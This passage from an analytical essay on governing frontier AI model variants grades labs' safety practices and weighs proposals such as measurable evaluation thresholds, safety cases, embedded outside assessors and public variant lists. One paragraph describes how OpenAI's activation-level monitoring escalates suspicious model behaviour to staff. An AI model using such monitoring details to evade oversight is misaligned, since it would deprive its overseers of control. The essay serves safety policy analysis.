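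| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The risk assessment grades are based on what companies did rather than what they promised, but they cover only each company's "current flagship models". A company that tested its flagship thoroughly and ignored its smaller models could therefore get the same grade as one that tested both. The index also covers whether companies prevent fine-tuning from disabling safeguards, but it counts this under current harms.

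Readers also can't easily tell from a low grade in the index whether a company ran few tests or published few results. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it can't independently verify their claims. To fill some of the gaps, it sent the companies a survey that included three questions on internal deployment, and five of the nine replied.

Some companies have a more basic documentation problem, with no published rules to apply to the invented family. The institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework, and it recommended that Mistral publish a full one. DeepSeek and Mistral release open weights, so other people can turn their models into variants that nobody has assessed.

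A company's safety framework may not cover variants well. Of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine addressed when or how often to run evaluations, and seven addressed drawing out a model's full capabilities. The policies from Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI addressed neither. These counts are based only on whether a policy mentions the subject, so they probably make the policies look better than they are. For example, a policy that requires testing before every release may not count a new reasoning setting as a release.

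### Proposals and their costs

Screening every variant would close the largest gap with fairly little effort, but following up would take much more. Europe's Code of Practice suggests about four weeks for most outside evaluations, so one team would need 24 weeks to evaluate all six invented variants in turn, or 12 weeks to evaluate only the three that scored above 80. Even 12 weeks would delay a company that releases new models every few weeks, unless several teams worked at once.

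The Future of Life Institute recommends that companies make their thresholds more measurable. It also wants OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before employees start using a model widely, which OpenAI appears to do in its November reviews. A measurable rule for variants might require a full assessment after any ten-point gain on a given test. The long-reasoning setting, the coding-tuned model and the successor would all trigger it. But as models improved and the test became too easy, the company would have to keep using it anyway or find a reliable way to compare old scores with those from a new test.

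OpenAI wants developers to produce safety documentation before continuing frontier reinforcement learning runs, which would catch some risky variants earlier. This requirement would probably cover the coding-tuned model and the successor, but it would not cover the long-reasoning setting or the reduced-refusal tier, because neither requires new training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

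Continuous monitoring could catch dangerous behaviour that tests failed to predict. OpenAI's new system runs small classifiers on a model's internal activity each time the model produces a token, which is a short piece of text. It passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This monitoring would be useful for the staff-only successor, although it takes extra computing power, but it can't protect anyone from a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen.

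Other proposals would give outsiders more say. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot the company started in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assessors evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The pilot has rules on secure on-site access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Embedded assessors could be particularly useful for variants if OpenAI let them see which versions it had decided not to test. But the arrangement takes up scarce specialists' time, and assessors who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it.

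Anthropic's existing rule on outside review would not help with the coding-tuned model, because it applies automatically only to models past the threshold for automated AI research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls that threshold "a very high bar".

For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends a stronger arrangement, in which third parties decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are good enough. One analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers would not need a new one for every release, but a company would have to persuade the third party that its variants belonged in the same category. This would be slower than letting the company decide, and Anthropic warns that countries would need to harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

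Governments could also help with variants that outsiders make. OpenAI wants governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release, and to require companies that host or deploy models to secure the systems they control. A cloud company that hosted the customer's fine-tuned model would then have some responsibility for it. But securing a model does not involve measuring what it can do, and the proposal would do little about people who run models on their own hardware.

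An easier step would be for each developer to publish a list of its variants, with the tests each had undergone and the results it had inherited. Outsiders could then see, without searching through several system cards, whether a pro mode or a small model had its own results. The list would take little work if the developer already kept one internally. Attackers might also learn from it which versions had been tested least, so the developer might have to give some details only to regulators or outside assessors.
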